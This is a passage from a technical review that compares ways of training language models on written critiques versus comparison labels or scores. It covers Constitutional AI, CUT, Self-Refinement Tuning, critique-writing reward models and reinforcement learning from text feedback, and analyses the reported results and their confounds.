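Comparison labels took a third of the human time that comments did and gave a much higher win rate. The reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 53.4% with 100 labels to 67.2% with 1,000 and 73.4% with 5,000. In 253 hours, the annotators could have made about 14,800 comparisons, which would probably have improved the reward model further.

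The comparison is also unfair to ILF because best-of-64 has to generate and score 64 summaries for every request. Most of the work in ILF happens during training, and the trained model then generates a single summary per request. Researchers could remove this difference by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the best of 64 summaries for each training post and comparing the result with ILF, since both models would then need the same amount of computation to produce a summary.

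The combined method's 50.8% is the basis for the claim that language feedback and comparison labels teach a model different things. Using the ILF model, a fine-tuned GPT-3, instead of FeedME to write the 64 summaries added 5.7 points. But Scheurer and colleagues did not try best-of-64 with the GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries. That model was as good as ILF on its own, so it might have gained just as much from selection. The result shows that fine-tuning and selection work well together, but not that the fine-tuning data has to come from comments.

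These figures also depend heavily on which labels researchers collect. When the same reward model trained on 90,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' earlier dataset, it predicted the new annotators' choices 68.6% of the time, less often than when it trained on 5,000 of the new labels. On the earlier dataset's own test, the model trained on the 90,000 comparisons did better. The number of labels or comments is therefore a poor measure of their value unless they cover the kind of responses the model will produce and the preferences of the people who will judge them.

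## Fine-tuning on critiques written by models

A model can write a useful comment on a response in seconds, while a person needs minutes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, justify using a model by citing the $40,000 that Scheurer and colleagues spent on annotations for one summarisation task. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model apply written rules partly because developers can change the rules without collecting new labels and anyone can read them, whereas nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. They also wanted ways to supervise models that may one day outperform the people checking them.

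Replacing human annotators with a model weakens the claim that a method learns human preferences, because a model trained on GPT-4's comments learns GPT-4's preferences, which only partly match people's. When Hu and colleagues tested their critic, GPT-4 Turbo, on human comparisons of chatbot responses, it agreed with the human choice 78.9% of the time. This is a respectable figure, since people also disagree with each other, but collecting more critiques will not correct the cases where GPT-4 consistently differs from people. In several of the experiments below, a GPT-4 model also graded the results, so a higher grade may mean only that the trained model has become more like the model that wrote the critiques.

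### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues began with a model that had learned to be helpful from human labels but had no training against harmful answers. The first stage of their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt that tries to draw out something harmful.
2. It criticises its answer according to a written principle, picked at random from a set of 16.
3. It revises the answer in light of the critique.
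4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with other principles, until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model learns to imitate all the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

In one example, the model recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Its critique is that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer advises against it. The researchers ran the procedure on 182,831 prompts, most of which a model had written.

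Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in conversation. The model from the first stage alone was less harmful than the helpful model it started from, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either of those models.

The critiques may have contributed little. Bai and colleagues compared revisions written after a critique with revisions requested directly, scoring both with a preference model trained on human labels. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers, apparently because the instruction to remove harmful content was enough. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they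 make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The second stage returns to comparison labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model labels the pair with the probability that each answer is the less harmful one under a given principle. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these labels with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture and used that model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than both the first-stage model and the one trained on human harmlessness labels.

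Constitutional AI's best results depend on comparison labels, and the critiques provide a better starting point for reinforcement learning. The comparison with models trained on human labels also favours Constitutional AI, because the crowdworkers who judged the final models were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections to an evasive one, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh or led it to add the same reassuring phrases to most of its answers.

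### Penalising the words at fault

In *Reasons to Reject?*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning on revisions makes poor use of a critique, because the model never learns directly from its mistake. Their method, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), uses the critique to find the faulty tokens and makes them less likely.

CUT looks for the tokens a critique is about by measuring the probability of each token in the response twice, once with the real critique in the prompt and once with false praise instead. A token that is much more probable with the critique is probably one of them. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a man as "a former American football player" and the critique is "Not capitalized."

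| Token | Probability after the critique | Probability after false praise | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.82 | 0.03 | Penalise |
| former | 0.94 | 0.94 | Keep |
| American | 0.76 | 0.93 | Keep |
| football | 0.99 | 0.99 | Keep |
| player | 0.02 | 0.03 | Keep |
| End of response | 0.89 | 0.85 | Keep |

CUT penalises a token if

P(token | x, critique) > λ P(token | x, praise)

where x is the instruction and the earlier tokens of the response, and λ is 1.1 or 1.2. If λ were 1, the method would also penalise the end of the response, since 0.89 is more than 0.85. The loss for a penalised token is

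−α P(token | x, critique)^γ log[1 − P(token | x)]

where α and γ control the strength of the penalty. With both set to 1, the word "a" adds 0.57 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5 without seeing the critique, and 0.09 once that probability has fallen to 0.1. The other tokens get the ordinary loss for imitating text. A second loss trains the model on good responses as usual, but on bad responses only with the critique in the prompt, so that it doesn't learn to write them unprompted.

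Xu and colleagues first trained two versions of Meta's LLaMA2-13b, one without instruction training and one already tuned for chat, on 1,317 human-written critiques from an existing dataset. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses to a set of instructions called AlpacaEval with those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Win rate, untuned model | Win rate, chat model |
|---|---|---|
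| No further training | 1.9% | 81.1% |
| Predict the critique | 7.1% | 33.2% |
| Condition on the critique | 10.2% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tune on revisions (ILF) | 4.0% | 79.3% |
| DPO on revisions and first responses | 3.1% | 83.2% |
| CUT | 61.1% | 90.7% |

The untuned model could barely follow instructions, so it could not write useful revisions for the two methods that need them. The comparison is fairer with the chat model, where CUT gained 9.6 points and DPO on revisions gained 2.1. Finding the faulty tokens was essential, because training failed to converge when the researchers penalised every token in a bad response. CUT also did best on summarisation, although most human comments in Scheurer and colleagues' data were about missing information. Omissions should be harder for CUT to handle because they leave no wrong word to penalise.

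Critiques from GPT-4 improved results only slightly more than human critiques did. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 critiqued the chat model's own responses to 1,000 instructions, and CUT trained the model on those critiques. The win rate was 89.8% after the first round, peaked at 91.7% after the fourth and then fell to 90.7%. The peak, reached after 4,000 GPT-4 critiques, was about one point higher than the result from 1,317 human critiques of other models' responses. Xu and colleagues say that the first round already beat training on the human critiques, but their figures show it slightly behind, both on win rate and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

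The study also compared critiques with scores, both from GPT-4. The researchers took four responses to each of 1,000 instructions, trained one model with DPO on pairs ranked by GPT-4's scores, and trained another with CUT on GPT-4's critiques. CUT's win rate was 37.5 points higher than DPO's for the untuned model and 23.0 points higher for the chat model. However, the researchers had GPT-4 write new critiques for CUT because those in the original dataset mostly praised the responses and gave worse results. The DPO data did not get a second round of annotation. Unlike DPO, CUT also trains the model to imitate good responses, which an untuned model particularly needs.

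### Learning to comment and revise

Hu and colleagues call their method Self-Refinement Tuning (SRT). A 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2, answers 25,000 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo lists the weaknesses of each answer, suggests improvements, gives a score from 1 to 10 and writes a revision. After removing badly formatted feedback and revisions that scored lower than the original, the researchers had about 22,000 examples. They fine-tuned models of three sizes with the loss

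loss = −log P(y, f, r | x)

where x is the instruction, y the first answer, f the feedback and r the revision. The model learns to write all three in sequence, and users see only the revision. This differs from ILF, whose final model answers directly.

In the second stage, the trained model responds to 75,000 new instructions, then criticises and revises its responses without help from GPT-4. It scores both versions, and DPO trains it on the pairs in which the revision scored higher. Unlike LLF, SRT therefore has a filter for failed revisions, although the filter relies on the model's own judgement.

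The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the earlier benchmark.

| Training | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu2 without preference training | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Tulu2 with DPO on about 64,000 existing preference examples | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| SRT, first stage | 12.6% | 20.2% |
| SRT, second stage | 15.9% | 25.8% |

SRT beat DPO with about a third as many pieces of feedback from GPT-4 in the first stage, but each piece was much longer and included a complete revision. SRT also roughly doubles the text the model has to generate for every request, and the larger SRT models gave longer answers than the DPO model. Length doesn't explain the result at 13 billion parameters, where SRT's answers were shorter.

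An ablation gives better evidence that the comments themselves helped. It used the first-stage 13-billion-parameter model and the original AlpacaEval, on which Tulu2 started at 78.9%.

| What the model learned to write | Win rate |
|---|---|
| First answer, full feedback and revision | 88.7% |
| The same, without the score | 87.6% |
| The same, without the suggestions | 85.9% |
| The same, without the weaknesses | 85.5% |
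| First answer and revision | 83.6% |
| Revision only | 84.2% |

Imitating GPT-4's revisions accounts for 5.3 points of the 9.8-point gain, and adding a first answer and feedback accounts for the other 4.5. With 805 test instructions, the standard error of the 4.5-point difference is about 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding a first answer without feedback didn't help. But at test time the model also writes feedback before revising its answer, so the extra reasoning may explain part of the advantage.

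Training the smaller models on their own feedback made them worse at judging answers. The 7-billion-parameter model agreed with human preferences 74.4% of the time after the first stage and 68.2% after the second, and agreement for the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. The 70-billion-parameter model hardly changed. SRT still raised the 13-billion-parameter model's win rate as judged by GPT-4.

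### Matching the feedback to the problem

Yu compared critiques, revisions and comparison labels from the same teacher, GPT-3.5, using the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna and 30,000 prompts. The method, Diverse AI Feedback, turns each kind of feedback into a preference pair:

- For a critique, GPT-3.5 suggests improvements and Vicuna revises its own answer. The revision is preferred to the original.
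- For a revision, GPT-3.5 rewrites Vicuna's answer itself. Its version is preferred to the original.
- For a comparison label, Vicuna writes two answers and GPT-3.5 picks the better one.

To decide which kind suits which problem, Yu estimates the information gain of each pair:

gain = H(base model) − H(ideal model)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the choice between the two answers. The base model, Vicuna, chooses each answer in proportion to its probability of writing it. The ideal model does the same after multiplying that probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's score from the open reward model OpenAssist. If Vicuna is equally likely to write either answer, its entropy is 1 bit. If the better answer's score is 2β higher, the ideal model chooses it 88% of the time and has an entropy of 0.53 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.47 bits.

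The formula works poorly when the base model is confidently wrong. If Vicuna gives the worse answer a 90% probability, its entropy is 0.47 bits. The same difference in scores brings the ideal model close to an even choice, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the gain is −0.52 even though the pair could correct a serious mistake.

A trial with 500 problems measured uncertainty by how low a probability Vicuna assigned to its own answer. Critiques did slightly better than the alternatives on the least uncertain third of problems, revisions did best on the middle third, and preference labels did best on the most uncertain third. Yu's examples suggest that Vicuna can use a critique on familiar problems but needs GPT-3.5 to write the revision on harder ones. They also suggest that on the most uncertain problems, two attempts by Vicuna differ enough in quality for a preference label to be informative.

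Yu then trained models on each kind of feedback. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Training data | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Critiques | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Revisions by GPT-3.5 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Comparison labels | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| One kind per prompt, at random | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three kinds for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| One kind per prompt, by uncertainty | 3.96 | 4.16 |

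Used alone, comparison labels beat critiques with both algorithms. This is close to the control missing from Ji and colleagues' experiments, because both answers in each labelled pair came from the model in training. Critique-based pairs therefore had no advantage from on-policy data, and they did worse on average. The experiment covered only text and used GPT-3.5 as an untrained critic, so the result may not hold for images or for LLF's trained feedback models. With DPO, critiques scored higher than labels on question answering (3.83 against 3.70) and level with them on dialogue, but clearly lower on summarisation (3.67 against 4.11).

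Task and uncertainty are hard to separate in these results. Of the 10,000 most uncertain prompts, 9,198 were summarisation, and only 12 summarisation prompts were in the least uncertain group. When Yu divided each task into its own three levels of uncertainty, only a third of the summarisation prompts had labels. The average OpenAssist score with DPO fell from 1.01 to 0.85, and more than 90% of the fall came from summarisation. Much of the method's success may therefore come from using labels for summaries. But assigning one kind of feedback to each whole task scored only 0.87, so uncertainty seems to add something. OpenAssist is a poor independent check on these results because it also supplied the rewards in the information-gain formula. Six researchers provided a better check on 300 answers. With DPO, they preferred the mixed method in 51.4% of cases and labels alone in 19.1%.

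The reward models in this study show another way that critiques can mislead. On a test covering all three kinds of pair, the reward model trained on critique-based pairs predicted the preferred answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the one trained on labels. But PPO produced a better model when it used the less accurate reward model. Telling a revision from a first attempt is probably easier than telling two ordinary answers apart, which PPO requires.

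### Reward models that write before they score

Critiques can also help a reward model reason before it gives a score. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, train such a model in three steps. First, it learns to reproduce critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model. It then writes its own critiques of the training responses. Finally, it learns to predict scalar rewards from the prompt, the response and its own critique. This last step uses the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

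On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, writing critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. When these models selected the best of 16 responses, critiques raised the win rate of the selected responses by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. Averaging the scores from several critiques improved accuracy on reasoning questions by at most 0.7 points.

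Using the 405B model's critiques instead of the reward model's own in the final training step lowered the best-of-16 win rates by 3.31 and 1.56 points, which would put them below those of the ordinary reward models. At test time the reward model has only its own, weaker critiques, so it needs to be trained to score from those.

A policy trained on these scores still receives only a number, without the reasons behind it. *CriticGen* (2026) avoids this by having one model score an answer, diagnose its weaknesses, suggest a change and rewrite the answer, all under the same rubric.

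Training on verdicts can also leave the critiques unreliable. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-GRM in 2025 with self-principled critique tuning, and the model writes its own principles for scoring (*Sailing by the Stars*). *EnGRICH* counts it among the reward models whose training still relies largely on whether the final preference is correct. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a model can reach the right one with a bad critique, and training will then reinforce that critique.

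Several 2026 methods therefore train the reasoning as well as the verdict, including *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) scores a critique by how many of its points match those in human critiques. *EnGRICH* trains a second model on human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover, and then computes

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

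where m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. Critiques that lead to the wrong verdict get no credit. If every attempt reaches the wrong verdict, the reward model sees which points it missed or got wrong and tries again, so some of the detail survives as text. With 12,000 human critiques and 48,000 comparisons that had only labels, this beat the other training methods on seven benchmarks.

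### The critic's knowledge

When GPT-4 comments on a small model's answer, the comment may contain a fact that the small model never knew. The small model could also have learned this fact from GPT-4's own answer, so an improvement doesn't show that critiques are a good format for teaching it. This transfer of knowledge is a confound when the critic is a stronger model, whereas human annotators are meant to pass on their knowledge and preferences. The confound affects SRT and Critique-out-Loud. It also affects LLF, where commercial models wrote some of the feedback, and *MM-RLHF*, where GPT-4o expanded the annotators' notes.

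Whether critiques help can depend on which model writes them. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a reward model built on LLaMA-7B answered 54.5% of reasoning comparisons correctly without critiques. Critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered this to 43.1%, while those from LLaMA2-70B-Chat raised it to 66.5% and those from GPT-4 Turbo to 75.0%. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that even GPT-4's critiques were often flawed, and they warn that a model fine-tuned on them copies the flaws. They instead combined critiques from four models, and kept a preference between two critiques only if the preferred one led to better revisions.

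Several of these studies include a control that separates the format from the teacher, at least in part.

| Control | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same teacher gives critiques or comparison labels | Yu | Labels did better on average |
| Same teacher gives critiques or scores | Xu and colleagues | Critiques with CUT did much better than scores with DPO |
| Keep the teacher's revisions but remove its feedback | Hu and colleagues | Win rate fell from 88.7% to about 84% |
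| The model criticises itself | Bai and colleagues | Critiques helped small models but not large ones |
| Critic smaller than the reward model | *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* | Accuracy on reasoning rose from 71.8% to 73.9% |

The smaller critic in the last row was again LLaMA2-7B-Chat, helping a reward model with 35 billion parameters. The gain is unlikely to come from the critic knowing more than the reward model, but it was small, and accuracy on safety questions fell by about a point. *ConsistRM* (2026) also improved reward models without human feedback. It rewarded critiques that were consistent with each other, and two models gained 1.3 and 1.6 points. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* also has the reward model write its own critiques and filters them before training.

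Xu and colleagues tried something similar for CUT by training a critic from the chat model itself. With 5,000 training examples, the critic's critiques raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 4.2 points, but with 3,000 they had little effect. GPT-4 wrote those examples, so the student could still have learned from GPT-4 through the critic. A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a model on GPT-4's critiques and another on the same amount of text from GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. Hu and colleagues' revision-only model comes closest, but it was trained on much less GPT-4 text than the full version.

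## Reinforcement learning with critiques

A model that receives critiques during training can come to depend on them. It writes a poor first answer, uses the critique to fix it and earns a reward for the improvement. Most users never write a critique, so they see only the first answer. Song and colleagues saw this problem when they gave a small model two attempts at each logic puzzle, with a critique in between. After training, the model solved 63.6% of the puzzles on its second attempt but only 35.2% on its first. A model trained on single attempts without critiques solved 37.3%.

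ILF and LLF avoid the problem because they train the model on the revision given only the original prompt. Reinforcement learning can do the same while the model makes new attempts throughout training and receives a reward for each one. It also lets researchers test how much a critique adds when the model already receives a reward.

### When every attempt fails

Much of this research builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of N answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

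A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N) / N

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Some versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

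If all eight answers to a prompt fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, but a critique can still point out a mistake in the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Song and colleagues trained, initially solved 5.8% of their logic puzzles. If all the puzzles were equally hard, 62% of groups of eight would contain no right answer. On another kind of puzzle, where the model solved 0.1%, the figure would be 99%.

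### Training the first answer on the second

Song and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback. Training on two attempts normally maximises the sum of the two rewards, which a model can raise just by getting better at using critiques. They care instead about the single-turn objective,

J = E[R(x0, y)], with y drawn from π(·|x0)

where x0 is the original prompt and π is the model. No critique appears in it. Their self-distillation method works towards this objective as follows:

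1. The model writes eight first answers to x0.
2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, writes a critique of up to 200 words on each answer.
3. The model sees the prompt, its answer and the critique, and writes a fresh solution, y1, that must not mention the critique.
4. A program or an AI judge gives each answer a reward.
5. Training changes the probability of writing y1 in response to x0 alone, in proportion to the advantage of y1.

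The choice of baseline, the average that the advantage is measured from, matters a great deal in the last step. The usual choice would be the average reward of the second answers. Suppose two of the eight first answers are right and the critiques are so helpful that all eight second answers are right. The average of the second answers is 1, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing from eight good solutions. If each second answer is right with probability p, this baseline gives no signal with probability

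p^N + (1 − p)^N

which is 66% for p = 0.95 and N = 8. The better the critic, the less the model learns. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first answers. In the example that average is 0.25, so each second answer has an advantage of 0.75. The signal fades only as the model learns to solve the problem unaided, or if critiques don't help it at all.

The model writes its second answers after seeing a critique, so they are not a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard correction multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y1|x0) / π(y1|x1), where x0 is the original prompt and x1 is that prompt with the first answer and the critique added. This makes the estimate of the single-turn gradient unbiased, but the ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens and can become very large. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the logarithm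 of the ratio averaged 142 over a whole answer, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10^61. Weights this large make training unworkable, and training remained unstable even when their size was limited. Song and colleagues dropped the correction and accepted some bias.

Song and colleagues also tested a version that, like ILF, trained only on successful revisions. It did worse than self-distillation, which makes failed revisions less likely.

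The reward checks only the final answer, so self-distillation can also reinforce bad reasoning. In one of the published examples, the model has to work out which of five islanders always lie. After the critique, it writes 14 steps, most of them about how one might approach such a puzzle. It then gives an answer that fits all five statements, but it hasn't derived that answer.

### Predicting the critique

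The second method trains the model to write the critique and leaves the revisions alone. Song and colleagues apply the loss that LLF uses for its separate feedback model to the model that answers users, as Weston did with a far smaller model. They add this loss, with a weight of 0.2, to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts.

The theoretical argument for why learning to criticise answers should improve them starts from the fact that a model learns little from rare rewards. If the model succeeds with probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of the reward gradient in any direction is at most √ε. Determining even the sign of one component of the gradient then takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, which is about 17 at a success rate of 5.8% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

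Collecting more attempts may not be enough, because the successful answers may all push the model's internal representation in the same few directions. Other directions that matter for the task would then hardly change. Every failed answer, by contrast, comes with a critique to predict, and Song and colleagues prove that this moves the representation in the neglected directions. Under their assumptions, the expected squared movement after T steps is

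ρ²λ² (T·V + T²·M²)

where ρ is the step size and λ the weight of the critique loss. V measures how much the updates vary from one critique to the next, and M measures the systematic difference between the critiques that the model expects and those it receives.

The theorem covers only movement of the representation, which need not improve the model. Its first term grows even when M is zero, so predicting varied but irrelevant text would move the representation too. The proof also assumes that the answers keep coming from the untrained model, which is roughly true only early in training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove any gain in reward, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

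A separate result suggests that critique prediction needs to be combined with a reward. Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to write critiques, using short comments from OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Its average score on five mathematics tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Part of the drop may have come from the comments, which were much less detailed than those in Song and colleagues' experiments.

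### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

All the results in the table are for first answers, written without a critique. Knights and Knaves is the puzzle about liars. In Binary Matrix, the model must find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path it must find a route around obstacles. Song and colleagues trained separate models on two collections of mathematics problems, DAPO and DeepMath. AI judges scored the writing from 1 to 10.

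| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
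| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on puzzles are far too large to be due to chance, given 200 test puzzles of each kind, but they partly reflect how badly ordinary GRPO failed. On Shortest Path, the model trained on single attempts got stuck answering "infeasible" regardless of the grid. If it did so throughout the test, its 38.5% score is the share of grids with no route. Critiques got the model past this failure, which is valuable, but a different reward or easier starting puzzles might have done so too.

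The problem that motivated the research did not arise on Binary Matrix, where ordinary GRPO with two attempts raised the accuracy of first answers to 95.0% and the special methods added less than three points. The untrained model almost never solved this puzzle, so the critiques may have helped mainly by producing the first rewarded answers.

In mathematics, the improvement over single-attempt GRPO is between 2 and 8 points on MATH500. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the largest improvement averages less than one extra problem solved. The model's improvement after receiving a critique helps explain the difference. After training with critique prediction on DAPO, the model scored 56.7% on MATH500 alone and 77.1% after a critique, so it had learned only part of what the critic could teach. On Knights and Knaves, the two figures were 88.0% and 91.0%. One method of reasoning solves every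 Knights and Knaves puzzle, and a model can learn it from critiques of other puzzles, whereas each competition problem may need a different idea.

Most of the gain in story writing on LitBench required little more than telling the model what the judge rewards. Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With only 20 training examples, it scored 8.25, well above both versions of GRPO. On WritingBench, which also covers business, legal and academic writing, the rewritten prompt lowered the score to 5.30. Self-distillation raised it by a point even though the model had trained only on stories, so some of what it learned was more general.

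### A critique against a one-word verdict

In one ablation, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a single sentence stating that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. This is the closest test in the literature of written critiques against bare labels, because only the text between the two attempts changed. The learner, rewards, group size and two-attempt format stayed the same.

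Full critiques gave better results with self-distillation on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, for first and second answers. The study shows the results only as curves, so the size of the difference is uncertain. With ordinary two-attempt GRPO, the type of feedback made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, so a detailed critique is of little use unless the training method also teaches the model to apply it in first answers.

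In this test, the verdict applies to a single answer rather than a pair. Both versions also kept the reward, so the ablation measures what critique text adds to a label, but not whether it can replace the label.

The budgets were equal only in the number of attempts. A 235-billion-parameter model had to analyse every answer before writing a critique, while a program could produce the one-sentence verdict. The comparison with single-attempt GRPO is even less equal, because the new methods generate a second answer whenever the first one fails, and Song and colleagues do not say that they gave GRPO extra attempts or computing time to compensate. Two-attempt GRPO is therefore the fairer baseline.

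Some of the critiques also contained the solution. In the published example from Shortest Path, the critic lists every cell on the route. In one from DeepMath, it points out an addition error and supplies the correct total. The critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so knowledge from a stronger teacher may again account for part of the gain. A test with a critic allowed to identify the faulty step but not correct it would help separate the explanations.

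### Learning without a second answer

Feedback from a program avoids the stronger teacher altogether. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used error messages and failed tests to train models on programming problems. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model doesn't write a revision. It rereads its original answer with the feedback in the prompt, and each token gets its own advantage:

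A_t = log[ π(token | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(token | x, earlier tokens) ]

where f is the feedback. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes "range(1, n + 1)". The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 before it saw the feedback and 0.1 afterwards. The advantage of that token is −2.2, and tokens that the feedback doesn't affect stay near zero. CUT also compares probabilities with and without a critique, but only to decide which tokens to penalise. SDPO uses the size of the change, and can make a token more likely as well as less. Rereading an answer is also much faster than writing a new one.

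The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, when trained with SDPO, and 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. On very hard problems, SDPO found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling, because it can learn from failures before the first success.

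Not all of this gain comes from error messages. If any attempt in the group solved the problem, SDPO puts that solution in the prompt, and it uses the error message only when none did. Hübotter and colleagues also tested science questions and tool use, where the model received no written feedback and learned only from its own successful attempts. After equal training time on the same hardware, SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tasks and GRPO averaged 66.6%, though GRPO did better in biology with both models they tried. Assigning credit token by token evidently helps even without a critique, as it did in the Peking group's sequence-to-sequence reward model.

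Some tasks take many steps and can fail long after the mistake that caused the failure. For these tasks, *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to predict in words what will happen after an action. Suppose a customer-service agent is about to issue a refund before looking up the order. The critic might predict that the payment system will reject the refund for lack of an order number and that the customer will have to start again. The critic writes several such predictions and turns them into a critique. The model uses the critique to revise the action, and training makes the revised action more likely. A single language model plays all these roles with different prompts.

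The method trains the critic by combining what happened in the next step with the critic's own prediction of what would follow. Much of classical reinforcement learning relies on the same idea, called a Bellman backup, but with numbers as the predictions. This approach lets the critic learn from stored records of single steps, so developers don't have to rerun every task each time the model changes. Hong and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on reasoning, web browsing and tool use with dialogue.

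Their theory still relies on numbers, however. It assumes that all the critiques of possible actions in a situation can be ranked from worst to best, for instance by how positive they are. A critic who praises one action for its speed and another for its tact may have no such ranking in mind.

### Words and scores from the same judge

The advantage of critiques is clearer if training on them works better than training on scores from the same judge. Luo and colleagues come close to making this comparison with their feedback-conditional policies, which learn to write the kind of response that would receive a given comment. GPT-5-nano wrote both a comment and a score for each answer in a single reply. Their method learned from the comments, while GRPO learned from the scores.

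By Bayes' rule, the ideal feedback-conditional policy is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

where π_ref is the original model, o a response and p(c | x, o) the probability that the judge would write comment c about it. Suppose the original model gives a correct, concise answer 10% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The judge calls the correct answer "correct and concise" with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.02. Asking for a "correct and concise" answer then raises the chance of getting the correct one from 10% to 82%.

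After initial training on stored answers, the model receives a favourable comment and writes an answer intended to earn it. The judge writes a new comment on that answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the new comment. If the judge criticises the answer, the model therefore learns to associate it with criticism rather than with the praise it was given as a target.

| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
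|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO on scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, without practice | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Comments, with practice | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Training on a judge's written comments worked about as well as training on the same judge's scores. The new method beat the best score-based method by 0.3 points in both columns, whereas making four training updates per batch of answers instead of one changed the new method's result by 3.4 points. A tie is still an achievement for a method that never maximises a score, but the method did use information beyond the comments. For the initial training, Luo and colleagues selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and they used the scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

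The model learned what the comments meant. It solved 68.5% of MATH500 when the requested comment was wholly positive and 17.1% when it was wholly negative. When the requested comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code. This sensitivity also made training unstable when the favourable comments included praise for concise answers, because the answers became shorter and drew more such praise. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

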